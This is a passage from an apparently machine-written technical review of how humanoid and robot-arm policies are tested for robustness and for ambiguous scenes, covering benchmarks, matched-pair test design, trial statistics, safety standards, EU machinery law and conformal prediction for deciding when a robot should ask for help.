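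*LIBERO-VPro* concludes that adapting to a changed scene is harder for these policies than coping with an ambiguous one. But in the ambiguous runs, the familiar interpretation was always correct, so a policy that ignored the second image of the bowl and carried on as usual would succeed every time. In an equivalent stockroom test, the robot would see a brown shape that might be a man but was actually cartons in every run, so a robot that always kept walking would get a perfect score.

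The low score on bowls that really were in a different position doesn't prove misperception either, since a policy that was never trained to turn a bowl over may fail even if it sees the bowl correctly. A better test of ambiguity would use the same image for both states and record whether the robot does anything to find out which is true.

### What improved between 2025 and 2026

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) tests robot policies under seven kinds of disturbance. Many policies did much worse when the camera or the arm started from a different position. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a different camera viewpoint and to 6.6% with a different starting pose for the arm.

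*ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a world-action model and compares it with 14 other entries on the same benchmark. This table gives the best score that any model reached in each year's comparison:

| What changed | Best in 2025 | Best in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 66.4% | 75.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 50.3% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 83.6% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 91.6% | 96.9% |
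| Background | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 96.4% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 85.7% |

The starting pose has gone from the worst problem to a minor one, at least for the best model. The camera viewpoint is now the worst problem. The 2026 scores come from more than one model. *ΔWAM* leads on starting pose, wording and noise, but scores 60.9% on viewpoint and 58.4% on layout.

Its overall score of 87.8% is higher than π0.5's 85.7% because the benchmark pools all runs and has more runs for some perturbations than for others. If each of the seven perturbations counted equally, π0.5 would lead by 86.5% to 83.4%. Scores also depend heavily on the details of training and testing. The same comparison lists π0 twice, with 13.8% on viewpoint in one entry and 61.0% in a rerun, a bigger gap than the one between the two years.

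The viewpoint problem is worse for two-armed robots, which are closer to humanoids. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a simulated two-arm benchmark, *ΔWAM* succeeded 92.2% of the time normally and 19.1% with a shifted camera. The best model in the shifted-camera test, π0.5, succeeded 45.6% of the time.

Moving the camera can make a robot policy fail even when the objects it needs stay in view. Cui and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 23% on one group of tasks although every object it needed was visible. Averaged over eight models, moving the camera 20 degrees around the table and changing its distance by about 20% cut success to 44.8%.

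A humanoid's viewpoint changes whenever it leans, turns its head or takes a step. Policies for humanoids usually learn from a camera that moves with the body, so their training should cover more viewpoints than that of a policy for an arm with a fixed camera. It is hard to tell from these results whether it covers enough.

### Several disturbances at once

Real disturbances often occur together. In a dim aisle, the camera uses longer exposures, which add blur, and the box in the robot's arms covers part of the view. If two disturbances each left a policy with 60% of its normal success rate and their effects were independent, the two together would leave 36%.

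Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 vision-language-action models (VLAs) with combinations of perturbations in *VLA-GAUGE*. The models' average robustness score fell from 16.5 when the perturbations came from one category to 2.9 when they came from three. The study used a few selected combinations, so the scores don't show how often a robot would encounter them.

### Do simulated results carry over to real robots?

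Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) checked this directly in *Colosseum V2*, a benchmark with 28 simulated tasks for one or two arms and 19 perturbations. They rebuilt five of the one-arm tasks in the real world and ran each under seven conditions, 20 times per condition.

Success rates in simulation explained only about half of the variation in success rates on the real arm (R² = 0.49). Simulation better predicted relative robustness, which is each result divided by the normal success rate. On that measure, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. A simulator may therefore give the wrong success rate for a robot but still show roughly how much a change in lighting reduces it.

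This is somewhat encouraging for the other benchmarks in this section. However, Morgan and colleagues tested only one policy on the real arm, a small one called ACT, and mostly changed colours, lighting and object sizes. They didn't shift the camera or cover part of the view, the perturbations that do the most harm elsewhere.

Their simulated comparison also shows why a policy's normal success rate has to be reported alongside its loss. Visual changes lowered ACT's success by about 29% on average and π0.5's by only 8–10%. But without these changes, π0.5 completed only 21.2% of the one-arm tasks and 12.6% of the two-arm tasks, while ACT completed 29.2% and 44.5%.

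ACT was almost unaffected when the researchers replaced its instructions with random words, and they suspect that it simply ignores them.

### Does training on disturbances help?

It helps with the disturbances that the training included. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus's perturbations, and Cui and colleagues compared it with the original:

| What changed | Original | With the extra training |
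|---|---|---|
| Direction of the fixed camera | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Position of the fixed camera | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Field of view of the fixed camera | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Mounting of the wrist camera | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Angle between camera and arm in the robot's calibration | 67.3% | 66.3% |

The training had varied the fixed camera but not the wrist camera, and the benefit didn't carry over to the wrist camera. Except in tests of the fixed camera, the two versions differed by at most two points. A benchmark that moved only the fixed camera would have made the trained version look generally robust.

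Extra training can also make a policy worse at some tasks. In a pilot, Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed under random camera positions. It then handled camera changes very well on two groups of short tasks, but its success on the long tasks under normal conditions fell to 69%. A second training mixture brought that back up to 85% but lost most of the gain on camera changes. Neither version beat the original overall.

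Xiao and colleagues had more success by finding where π0.5 failed and training it on those cases. On new scenes, its robustness score under one chosen combination of perturbations rose by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 points after training on LIBERO-Plus's single perturbations. This fits the other results, because the training again matched the test.

Engineers can only train a policy on disturbances that someone has thought of, and training on some of these can teach it the wrong behaviour. A policy that practises finishing its task while a mask covers part of the image learns to carry on without that part, which is useful when the mask hides a carton but wrong when it hides a person.

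### Errors in the robot's sense of its own position

Two of the benchmarks appear to contradict each other about proprioception. In LIBERO-MOR, noise in the reported position of the robot's hand was the second most damaging perturbation, after covering the image. In LIBERO-RIG, it was the least damaging of the eleven. The results for OpenVLA-OFT show how far apart they are:

| Typical error in hand position | LIBERO-RIG, error only in what the policy receives | LIBERO-RIG, error in the controller's own estimate | LIBERO-MOR |
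|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 97.2% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 cm | 96.0% | 47.0% | Not tested |
| 3 cm | Not tested | Not tested | 24.0% |
| 5 cm | 91.8% | Not tested | 11.5% |

The likely explanation is that the policy receives the hand's position as an input, and the controller also uses it to carry out each movement. If only the policy's copy is wrong, the cameras still show where the hand is and the arm still moves correctly, whereas an error in the controller's copy sends the arm to the wrong place even if the policy interprets the images correctly. LIBERO-MOR lists this noise as a change to the robot's "state", so it may have reached the controller, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a change to the policy's input. Their noise also included larger errors in the hand's angle, and their results include the unexplained fixed drop in performance.

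OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 6.5% when Chen and colleagues replaced all proprioception with zeros, but the model did as well as usual when Cui and colleagues gave it random or frozen readings. Perhaps zeros disrupt the network because they are so unlike anything in the training data, while wrong but plausible readings don't. Neither paper compares its results with the other's.

As Cui and colleagues point out, a faulty joint sensor on a real robot would usually mislead both the policy and the controller, so their finding of no harm understates the danger. The danger should be even greater for a humanoid, because its whole-body controller needs those readings to keep it upright.

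### Success is not the same as safety

LIBERO's tasks involve bowls, drawers and groceries, but no people. A run succeeds if the right objects end up in the right places, even if the arm knocks something over on the way. An arm that stops because a mask covers 40% of its view fails, although stopping would usually be the right decision near people. π0.5's success rate drops to 21.5% under that mask, but the score doesn't distinguish runs in which the arm did nothing from runs in which it swung into something. The hazard benchmarks discussed earlier cover harm, but most of them test a model's answers rather than a robot's actions.

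In one experiment, *LIBERO-VPro* also records what the gripper touched. When another object stood in the target's usual place, the gripper touched only that object in a substantially larger share of runs. These runs are worse than ones in which the arm touches nothing, but both count as failures in the success rate.

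## How should a humanoid be tested on ambiguous scenes, and how much testing is enough?

A humanoid that shares a stockroom with people has to stop when a brown shape is a person and keep walking when it is only cartons. Existing benchmarks don't test this directly, so an engineer checking whether a robot is safe in a particular building has to design most of the test.

### Listing what a site can produce

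The engineer can begin by walking the robot's routes with a camera at its head height, noting each place where the view could be read in two ways. The five kinds of ambiguity (hidden evidence, two equally good readings, missing context, conflicting sources and unclear instructions) make a useful checklist. People who work there can add cases an outsider would miss, such as the bottom shelf where they kneel to read labels.

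Past accidents can suggest more scenes to test. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids and people from 48 papers, 15 industrial reports and 63 online videos. Wen classed 13 of them, or 10.3%, as movements caused by a perception error. Of the 241 warning signs that preceded the events, 18% concerned perception, such as a blocked view, and 15% concerned human behaviour, such as crouching or reaching in quickly. About 73% of the accidents had two or more warning signs within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so the test scenes should include combinations of signs, such as a worker crouching just as the box in the robot's arms blocks its view.

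The percentages are weak evidence because they depend on what people choose to film and publish. Viewers also can't easily tell whether the robot misread the scene or an operator steered it badly. Wen names five robots, including Atlas and Digit but none from Unitree, whose robots were involved in several of the accidents at Chinese shows.

### Scenes in matched pairs

For each ambiguity on the list, the engineer builds two scenes that differ only in the cue that should decide the robot's action:

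| Kind of ambiguity | First version | Second version | What the robot should do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden evidence | A dummy crouches behind cartons with one boot showing | The same cartons with nobody behind them | Stop or keep clear only in the first |
| Two readings | A brown sleeve fills a gap in the stack | A crushed carton corner fills the same gap | Stop or keep clear only in the first |
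| Missing context | An actor stretches, then lies still on the floor | The actor stumbles, then lies in the same position | Offer help only in the second |
| Conflicting sources | A loudspeaker plays a voice from behind the cartons | It plays the same voice from the next aisle | Check behind the cartons only in the first |
| Unclear instruction | "Put it with the others", with one stack in view | The same words, with two stacks in view | Ask only in the second |

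The robot earns a point only if it acts correctly in both versions. A robot that always stops, or one that never does, would get half of the stop-or-go scenes right but none of the pairs. A robot that stops at random with probability s gets a pair right with probability s(1 − s), which is at most 25%. Doshi and colleagues used the same kind of scoring for their picture anagrams. The test with ambiguous bowls in *LIBERO-VPro* lacked this safeguard because the familiar reading was always correct.

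The test crew has to avoid giving away the answer by accident. If they always shift the stack a little to make room for the dummy, a policy could learn to look for shifted stacks. They should build both versions from the same cartons, run them in random order and move the dummy between runs. The developers shouldn't train on these scenes.

Some pairs of scenes should look identical from where the robot starts, with the cue that distinguishes them visible only from another angle. The robot then has to find out which scene it is facing before it comes close, for instance by leaning to one side or asking. In other pairs, the crew can show less and less of a person, from a whole arm to a hand to a fingertip, to find out how much the robot needs to see.

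### What to record

Ten pairs make 20 scenes. With three light levels, three directions of approach and five repeats, testing them takes 900 runs, or 60 hours at four minutes per run. Reporting only a single success rate would discard most of the information from those runs.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Hazardous runs without a protective response, divided by all hazardous runs | A robot that walks on regardless |
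| False alarms | Harmless runs with a needless stop or detour, divided by all harmless runs | A robot that stops for every brown shape |
| Requests for help | Share of runs with a request, counted separately for cases the robot could have settled alone | A robot that leaves its work to people |
| Consistency | Share of repeats in which the robot makes its most common choice for that scene | A robot that gets a scene right by luck |
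| Physical consequences | Closest distance, speed at that moment, contact force, dropped loads and falls | Misses that differ in how much harm they do |

Two robots might each fail to detect four dummies out of 100, but one passes slowly, half a metre away from them, while the other walks into them at full speed. For this reason, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, call for measures that grade failures by severity. They also point out that a robot can output a sensible plan and then act against it, or act correctly for the wrong reason. If the robot's model can produce a description of the scene in words, the engineer should record it alongside the robot's movement, not in place of it.

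### Simulators, dummies and recordings

Sinha and colleagues call real-world safety testing slow, expensive and "unsafe by definition". They conclude that the case for a robot's safety has to rest heavily on question-and-answer benchmarks, simulation and a limited number of carefully analysed hardware trials.

A simulator can run thousands of pairs overnight and simulate a worker standing up in the robot's path. But it can only reproduce the sensor faults and human behaviour that someone has built into it. Learned simulators, called world models, have a similar limit because they are bad at predicting events unlike those in their training data.

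Staged trials use the robot's real cameras, legs and delays. Their weakness is the dummy, which doesn't breathe, shift its weight or call out. A very perceptive robot might recognise that it isn't a person and walk past it, which would count as a miss. Motors and a loudspeaker would make the dummy more lifelike, and the crew can check the easier scenes with an actor behind a strong transparent screen.

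Recordings from working robots contain real people, and they are the only one of these sources that shows how often each ambiguity occurs. An engineer can replay them through a new policy and compare its decisions with the old one's. However, the recorded images don't change when the new policy turns left where the old one turned right, so replay shows the new policy's first wrong decision but not what would have followed.

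Engineers can also combine simulated and staged runs to estimate how often a robot misses hazards. Suppose a robot misses 3% of hazards in 10,000 simulated scenes. An engineer stages 200 of those scenes with a dummy, and the robot misses the hazard in 14 of them, compared with 6 of the same 200 in simulation. The difference of 8 in 200 is four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3% + 4% = 7%.

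The 200 staged runs give the same figure on their own, and the simulation may add little precision. If the robot missed 10 scenes only in reality and 2 only in simulation, the corrected estimate is uncertain by about 3.4 points, compared with 3.5 for the staged runs alone. If every simulated miss was also a real one, the uncertainty falls to 2.7 points. Simulation therefore reduces the number of staged trials needed only to the extent that the robot fails in the same scenes in both. *Colosseum V2* found that simulation was only a rough guide to real success rates, so a large reduction seems unlikely for now.

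### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose that the tests show a robot missing 4% of hazards and raising a false alarm in 30% of harmless scenes. In the stockroom, one ambiguous shape in 200 turns out to be a person. Over 10,000 encounters, this is what to expect:

| What the shape is | Robot stops | Robot walks on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Only cartons | 2,985 | 6,965 | 9,950 |
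| Total | 3,033 | 6,967 | 10,000 |

Only 48 of the 3,033 stops, or 1.6%, are for a person. The rest are needless stops for cartons, which take almost 17 hours at 20 seconds each. Because the robot so rarely stops for a colleague, the staff may well start waving it on without looking.

The matched-pair test wouldn't show this problem directly, because half of its scenes contain a hazard and so 76% of the same robot's alarms in the test would be real. If the test scenes resemble those in the stockroom, an engineer can use the test's miss and false-alarm rates there, but has to recalculate the share of alarms that are real for each site.

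Overall accuracy is even more misleading. This robot makes the right choice in 70% of the 10,000 encounters, but a robot that never stops for anyone would be right in 99.5%.

If better perception cut the false alarm rate to 3%, the robot would still make about 300 needless stops, and 14% of its alarms would be real. Making the robot less sensitive would also reduce false alarms, but it would cause more misses. If misses rose from 4% to 20%, the robot would walk on towards 10 people instead of 2.

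### How many clean runs are enough?

A robot that passes every trial may still have a failure rate above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

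| Clean trials | Failure rate, with 95% confidence | Time at four minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Below 4% | 5 hours |
| 200 | Below 1.5% | 13 hours |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 200 hours |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | 2,000 hours |

By this rule, the robot in *STEP* that walked backwards on stairs in all 20 trials could still fail as often as 15% of the time. The rule applies only when no trial fails. After one failure, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials.

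Staging the hazard saves most of this work. Suppose the warehouse's limit is one missed person in 10,000 encounters. If one encounter in 200 involves a person, the robot has to miss fewer than 2% of them, and 150 trials with a dummy, with no misses, are enough to show that. Without staging, testers would have to watch 30,000 ordinary encounters to see about the same number of people.

The shortcut works only if the dummy trials are as hard as the real encounters and the figure of one in 200 is right. If one encounter in 50 involves a person, a robot that misses 2% of them will miss four people in 10,000 encounters instead of one. So the engineer still needs recordings from the site to count how often encounters involve a person.

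### When 200 runs count as ten

Repeating a scene doesn't produce independent trials. If 200 clean runs consist of ten scenes repeated 20 times each, and a robot that passes a scene once always passes it, then the engineer has really tested ten scenes. Ten clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

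Usually the repeats are partly related. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of repeats per scene and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 repeats and ρ = 0.5, the 200 runs are worth about 19, and the limit is about 16%. More scenes therefore help far more than more repeats, although a few repeats are necessary to measure consistency.

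Consecutive camera frames aren't independent trials, and neither are the robots in a fleet. A thousand robots with the same software share its blind spots. If none of them has encountered a worker in brown overalls, their combined operating hours don't show how they would respond to one.

Developers can also bias the count. If they fix the policy after each failure and rerun the same scenes until all of them pass, the final run measures how well they fitted the policy to those scenes. Stopping the test when the results look good also biases the count.

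### Looking for failures on purpose

Random trials rarely include the worst combination of light, clothing and posture, so engineers can search for it instead. They start with a scene the robot handles, change it step by step and keep the changes that bring the robot closer to failing. Software companies call such deliberate attacks red teaming. Sinha and colleagues consider it standard practice for AI systems but still new in robotics, and they want programs to generate the difficult scenes automatically.

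A search of this kind doesn't produce a failure rate. If it finds 50 failures in 1,000 attempts, the robot might still fail far less than 5% of the time at work, because the search picked scenes for their difficulty. If it finds none, it may have missed the scenes where the robot fails.

The two methods work best in sequence. The engineer first searches for failures, the developers fix them, and the failures become new matched pairs. Then the engineer draws scenes at random from the site, excluding any used in the search or training, and counts the failures.

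### Standards for misreading and for balance

The standard closest to the problem, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits in the system's performance. The standard excludes the electronic faults that ISO 26262 covers. It addresses failures such as the software's misjudgement in the Tempe crash.

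The standard covers functions for which "proper situational awareness is essential to safety" and which depend on complex sensors and algorithms. That description would also fit a humanoid, but the standard applies only to series-production road vehicles, so a humanoid's maker can use the method but cannot claim conformity.

A second edition of the standard is under way. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, dates the decision to revise it to 14 October 2025, and ISO lists the new edition as an approved project. ISO also has a committee draft that applies the idea to earth-moving machinery.

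ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that have to balance actively and could become unstable without power. According to the proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't deal with such machines. ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change. Novanta, a supplier taking part in the standard's development, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028.

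Even then, the standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't cover the shops and theme parks where many new humanoids go. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls completely, so many show robots are excluded on both grounds.

ISO points to ISO 13482 for robots outside industry. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook dynamic stability and untrained users. He told The Robot Report that a 2025 study of the gaps was only a starting point, with test protocols and routes to certification still to come.

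China, where most of the humanoids in the accident reports were made, has only recently started work on binding rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan that includes methods for testing and grading robots' capabilities by 2028. On 2 December 2026, the industry ministry announced that it would seek comments until 9 December on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on ethical design and two on electrical and mechanical safety, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The ethics standard would require a tamper-proof identity code for each robot and the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, but Xinhua mentions no test of whether the robot can recognise a person.

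### What European law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027. The EU amended the law in July 2026, and *Webinar*, an announcement from the Swedish research institute RISE, still gave that date in the autumn.

A stockroom humanoid would probably count as "autonomous mobile machinery". Depending on the risk assessment, such a machine has to work in an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect any human, domestic animal or other obstacle that could create a danger, or both. If the state of the art puts a legal objective out of reach, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible, so "any human" may not mean zero misses. The law doesn't set a permitted miss rate or a number of trials.

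Some of its other requirements would help with ambiguous scenes. The manufacturer has to establish the limits of the safety functions and, where applicable, enable users to test those functions, describing the procedure where appropriate. A warehouse could use this to ask for a test with a half-hidden dummy. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy must also allow data on their safety decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year. It serves only to show the authorities that the machine conforms, so the rule wouldn't entitle an injured worker, or a family like the one in Xiangyang, to see it.

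The law's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning after its sale clearly qualifies, but a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes might not. This matters because safety functions that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour always need an outside assessment. The manufacturer of an ordinary device for detecting people can assess it alone if it follows a suitable harmonised standard, according to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026).

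The law may not cover some humanoids. It excludes specific equipment for fairgrounds and amusement parks, and household appliances that certain other EU laws cover, so a maker might argue that a home humanoid is an appliance. Exhibitors may show a machine that doesn't comply if a sign says so, but the law still requires adequate protection for people during demonstrations.

Since the July amendment, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also no longer apply directly to machinery. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as training data quality and human oversight, to apply from 2 August 2028. The UK department expects relatively few current machines to meet the high-risk definition.

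In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the gap on behalf of European trade unions. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The forklift keeps no record that could show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee.

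They go too far in saying that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since it already requires some machines to record their safety decisions. Their objection is stronger on training data, for which the regulation has no specific rule until 2028. A detector trained without examples of crouching workers can fail even when every component works as designed.

### Can anyone certify a robot that does everything?

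These calculations assume that the engineer knows which scenes to sample. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that carries boxes along three aisles, but Sinha and colleagues argue that it fails for generalist robots, which people can ask to cook, clean or repair a car.

Robot safety has traditionally meant keeping the robot and its surroundings out of dangerous physical states, such as a collision or a fall. Engineers can define those states mathematically and sometimes prove that a controller avoids them. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with semantic safety, which depends on what things mean in context. Handing over a blueberry is harmless unless the blueberry is whole and the recipient is one year old. Switching off a building's electricity may be safe only during scheduled maintenance.

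They see physical and semantic problems as the ends of a scale. Towards the semantic end, the judgement depends more on context and the harm can come much later than the mistake. The crouching worker is mostly a physical problem once the robot has recognised him. The person lying on the living-room floor is closer to the semantic end, because the robot needs to know how they got there.

Nobody can list every semantic hazard in a home, so testers can't draw a random sample of them. If a robot folds towels 30,000 times without an incident, testers still can't put an upper limit on how often it will mix two dangerous cleaning products. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* is a position paper and doesn't test its proposals, but this part of its argument follows from how sampling works.

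*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, cybersecurity and social questions. It also found that key standards lagged behind the technology.

One option is to certify the robot for a specific job rather than for every use. The Machinery Regulation goes some way toward this by forbidding control systems with self-evolving behaviour from taking a machine beyond its "defined task and movement space". That suits a stockroom robot, but a maker who advertises a robot for any household chore would have trouble defining the task.

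Learned perception is also hard to test, even for a single job. Nobody can write an exact specification of what a partly hidden person looks like in pixels, so engineers can't check perception against a specification as they would a braking system. They have to rely on tests, and they often can't inspect all the data used to train a ready-made model. Sinha and colleagues ask what "outside the training data" would mean for a model trained on the internet.

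A demonstration doesn't fill this gap, because a polished video leaves out the rare scenes that matter here. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of iMerit thinks buyers should ask a company to show how its robots learn from failures in use. iMerit sells data services for AI, so Cass has an interest in that answer.

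Updating a robot to learn from its failures also changes the policy that passed the test, so the earlier failure-free runs don't measure the new policy. Repeating 30,000 trials after each update would occupy 20 robots for 100 hours each. Sinha and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation, as in autonomous driving. A developer could rerun the matched pairs after every update, add newly sampled scenes, and install the update on a few supervised robots before the rest of the fleet.

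## What can a robot do when it cannot tell what it is seeing?

A robot that can't tell whether a brown shape is a carton or a man has five basic options, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Option | What it costs | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Look again from another angle | A second or two | The new view may fit the same two readings |
| Use another sensor | Little time, but someone has to buy and maintain it | The other sensor has blind spots too |
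| Ask | Several seconds and a person's attention | Nobody answers, or someone answers without looking |
| Slow down | A longer trip | A person may appear too close even for a slow robot |
| Stop | The job waits until something changes | The robot may lose its balance, or leave someone without help |

The robot shouldn't always try them in this order. If a person could be near its path, it should slow down first, because that gives it time for the other options. A robot four metres from the stack reaches it in four seconds at one metre per second, but takes about 13 seconds at 0.3 metres per second.

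A small head movement often reveals little more of the man behind the stack. If the edge of the stack is D metres from the robot and the man is d metres behind that edge, moving the head sideways by s uncovers a further s × d / D of him. With the edge 2 metres away and the man half a metre behind it, a 20-centimetre lean uncovers 5 centimetres, or half the width of a hand. A one-metre sidestep uncovers 25 centimetres.

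A thermal camera can distinguish a warm man from a carton of the same colour, but it cannot detect him behind a stack of cartons, because cardboard blocks heat as well as light. A ceiling camera could see behind the stack. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, is working with the safety company FORT Robotics on systems that give a robot information from beyond its own sensors, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026).

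### Why a model's confidence is a poor guide

These options help only if the robot first detects that it is unsure. Its model can be asked to state how confident it is, but the stated confidence is also generated text, and nothing in the way the model produces it guarantees that answers marked "90% sure" are right 90% of the time.

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers are more useful, but they can also mislead. In Gavrikov and colleagues' test, Gemma-4-12B typically put nearly all its probability on one answer even when a picture supported two answers. A robot that asked for help only when its confidence was below 90% would rarely ask about such pictures.

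A robot's confidence in its answer also doesn't show which part of the image caused the doubt. Abrini and Chetouani (2026) raise this objection in *CLUE* to systems that use confidence to decide when the robot should ask for clarification. To ask a sensible question or take a better look, the robot needs to know where the second possible object is.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable probabilities into a rule with a known error rate. KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, was the first to use it to decide when a robot guided by a language model should ask for help. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues, 2025) outlines how KnowNo works. A language model proposes four actions, labelled A to D, and then assigns a probability to each letter. If more than one action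 gets a high probability, the robot asks a person.

Conformal prediction determines what counts as high. Suppose an engineer will accept a 10% error rate:

1. The engineer collects 99 scenes from the site and labels each with the right option. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each scene, the engineer calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
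3. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. The 90th smallest score is the cut-off.
4. At work, the robot calculates 1 minus the probability for every option and keeps those at or below the cut-off.
5. If one option passes, the robot acts on it. If several pass, or none does, it asks.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so an option needs a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives the brown shape an 80% chance of being a carton, 17% of being a person and 3% of being a sack, both "carton" and "person" pass, so the robot asks. If the model gives "carton" 96%, only "carton" passes and the robot walks on.

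The method works because the new scene comes from the same source as the other 99. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option passes. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If an overconfident model gave the right option only a 1% chance in ten of the 99 scenes, the cut-off would rise to at least 0.99, and almost every option with a 1% chance would pass. The robot would keep its error rate but ask far more often.

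### Where the guarantee stops

The 90% guarantee is an average over all scenes, which isn't good enough for rare hazards. If only one brown shape in 200 is a person, a robot could rule out "person" every time and still beat 90%. The engineer can fix this by calibrating separately on scenes that contain a person. With 99 such scenes, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1%, using the largest score as the cut-off. Guaranteeing 0.1% takes 999 such scenes.

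The 10% error rate is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, one robot's true error rate will often be about three percentage points higher or lower.

The guarantee no longer holds when the robot works at a site that differs from the one where the calibration cases were collected. Suppose an engineer calibrates the robot in a bright warehouse where everyone wears orange vests, then sends it to a dim one where they wear brown overalls. The model gives "person" a lower probability when a person is there, so the right option falls below the cut-off more often. If this happens in 30% of scenes, the robot makes three times as many errors as the guarantee allows, and the engineer cannot tell from the calculation.

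The same can happen at one site when winter comes or the developer updates the model. The engineer then has to collect and label new scenes. A robot can check for some changes, for example by measuring how dark its images are, but it can't calculate its new error rate without correct labels for the new scenes.

### Can models tell when to ask?

Chisari and colleagues trained a VLM with seven billion parameters to handle ambiguous requests. The model lists the objects the request needs, judges from the camera image whether the request is ambiguous, and if so asks a question. It then uses the answer to locate the right object. They made two datasets, each with 800 pairs of an image and a request. One came from a simulated table of blocks and bowls, and the other from a real office and kitchen. They used half of each dataset for testing.

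On a real robot arm, the trained model, which could ask which object the user meant, succeeded in 97.1% of 240 attempts. An older system that couldn't ask succeeded in 69.6% of 240. Most of the gain came from attempts in which the user wanted a different object from the one in the demonstrations, such as the yellow cup instead of the blue one. Average success in those attempts rose from 10% to 96.7%, compared with a rise from 89.4% to 97.2% in the others.

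The model was much worse at deciding whether it needed to ask. On the real photographs, it flagged 78% of the ambiguous requests, but only 48% of its flags were correct. About half of the requests were ambiguous, so always asking would have been right about half the time. KnowNo did no better in the same test, even though the researchers gave it a correct list of the objects.

Abrini and Chetouani's system, CLUE, detects ambiguous requests using the attention inside PaliGemma 2, a VLM with three billion parameters. It measures how strongly the words of a request attend to each part of the image. If the image shows two apples, only one of them red, "the apple" produces two peaks of attention and "the red apple" produces one. A small convolutional network uses this attention map to estimate the chance that the request is ambiguous. They trained it on about 4,000 pairs of images and requests,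 many of them simulated.

The detector's F1 score was 0.846 on scenes like those it was trained on and 0.765 on 200 pairs based on unfamiliar real photographs. A version that only answered yes or no scored higher, at 0.907 and 0.836, but its attention maps were noisy and no longer showed where the confusion was. CLUE also has a part that holds the conversation and then marks the object. Given a complete conversation, it marked the right object 75.66% of the time, compared with 71.2% for an earlier system. All these tests used images and recorded conversations, with no robot.

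This table shows how often each detector would ask. The last column is estimated from the published scores, assuming that about half of the requests were ambiguous:

| Detector and test | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when the request is clear |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, Chisari and colleagues' real photographs | 81% | 85–90% |
| Chisari and colleagues' model, same photographs | 78% | about 80% |
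| CLUE's yes-or-no version, same photographs | 64% | about 7% |
| CLUE's attention map, unfamiliar real photographs | 87% | about 41% |

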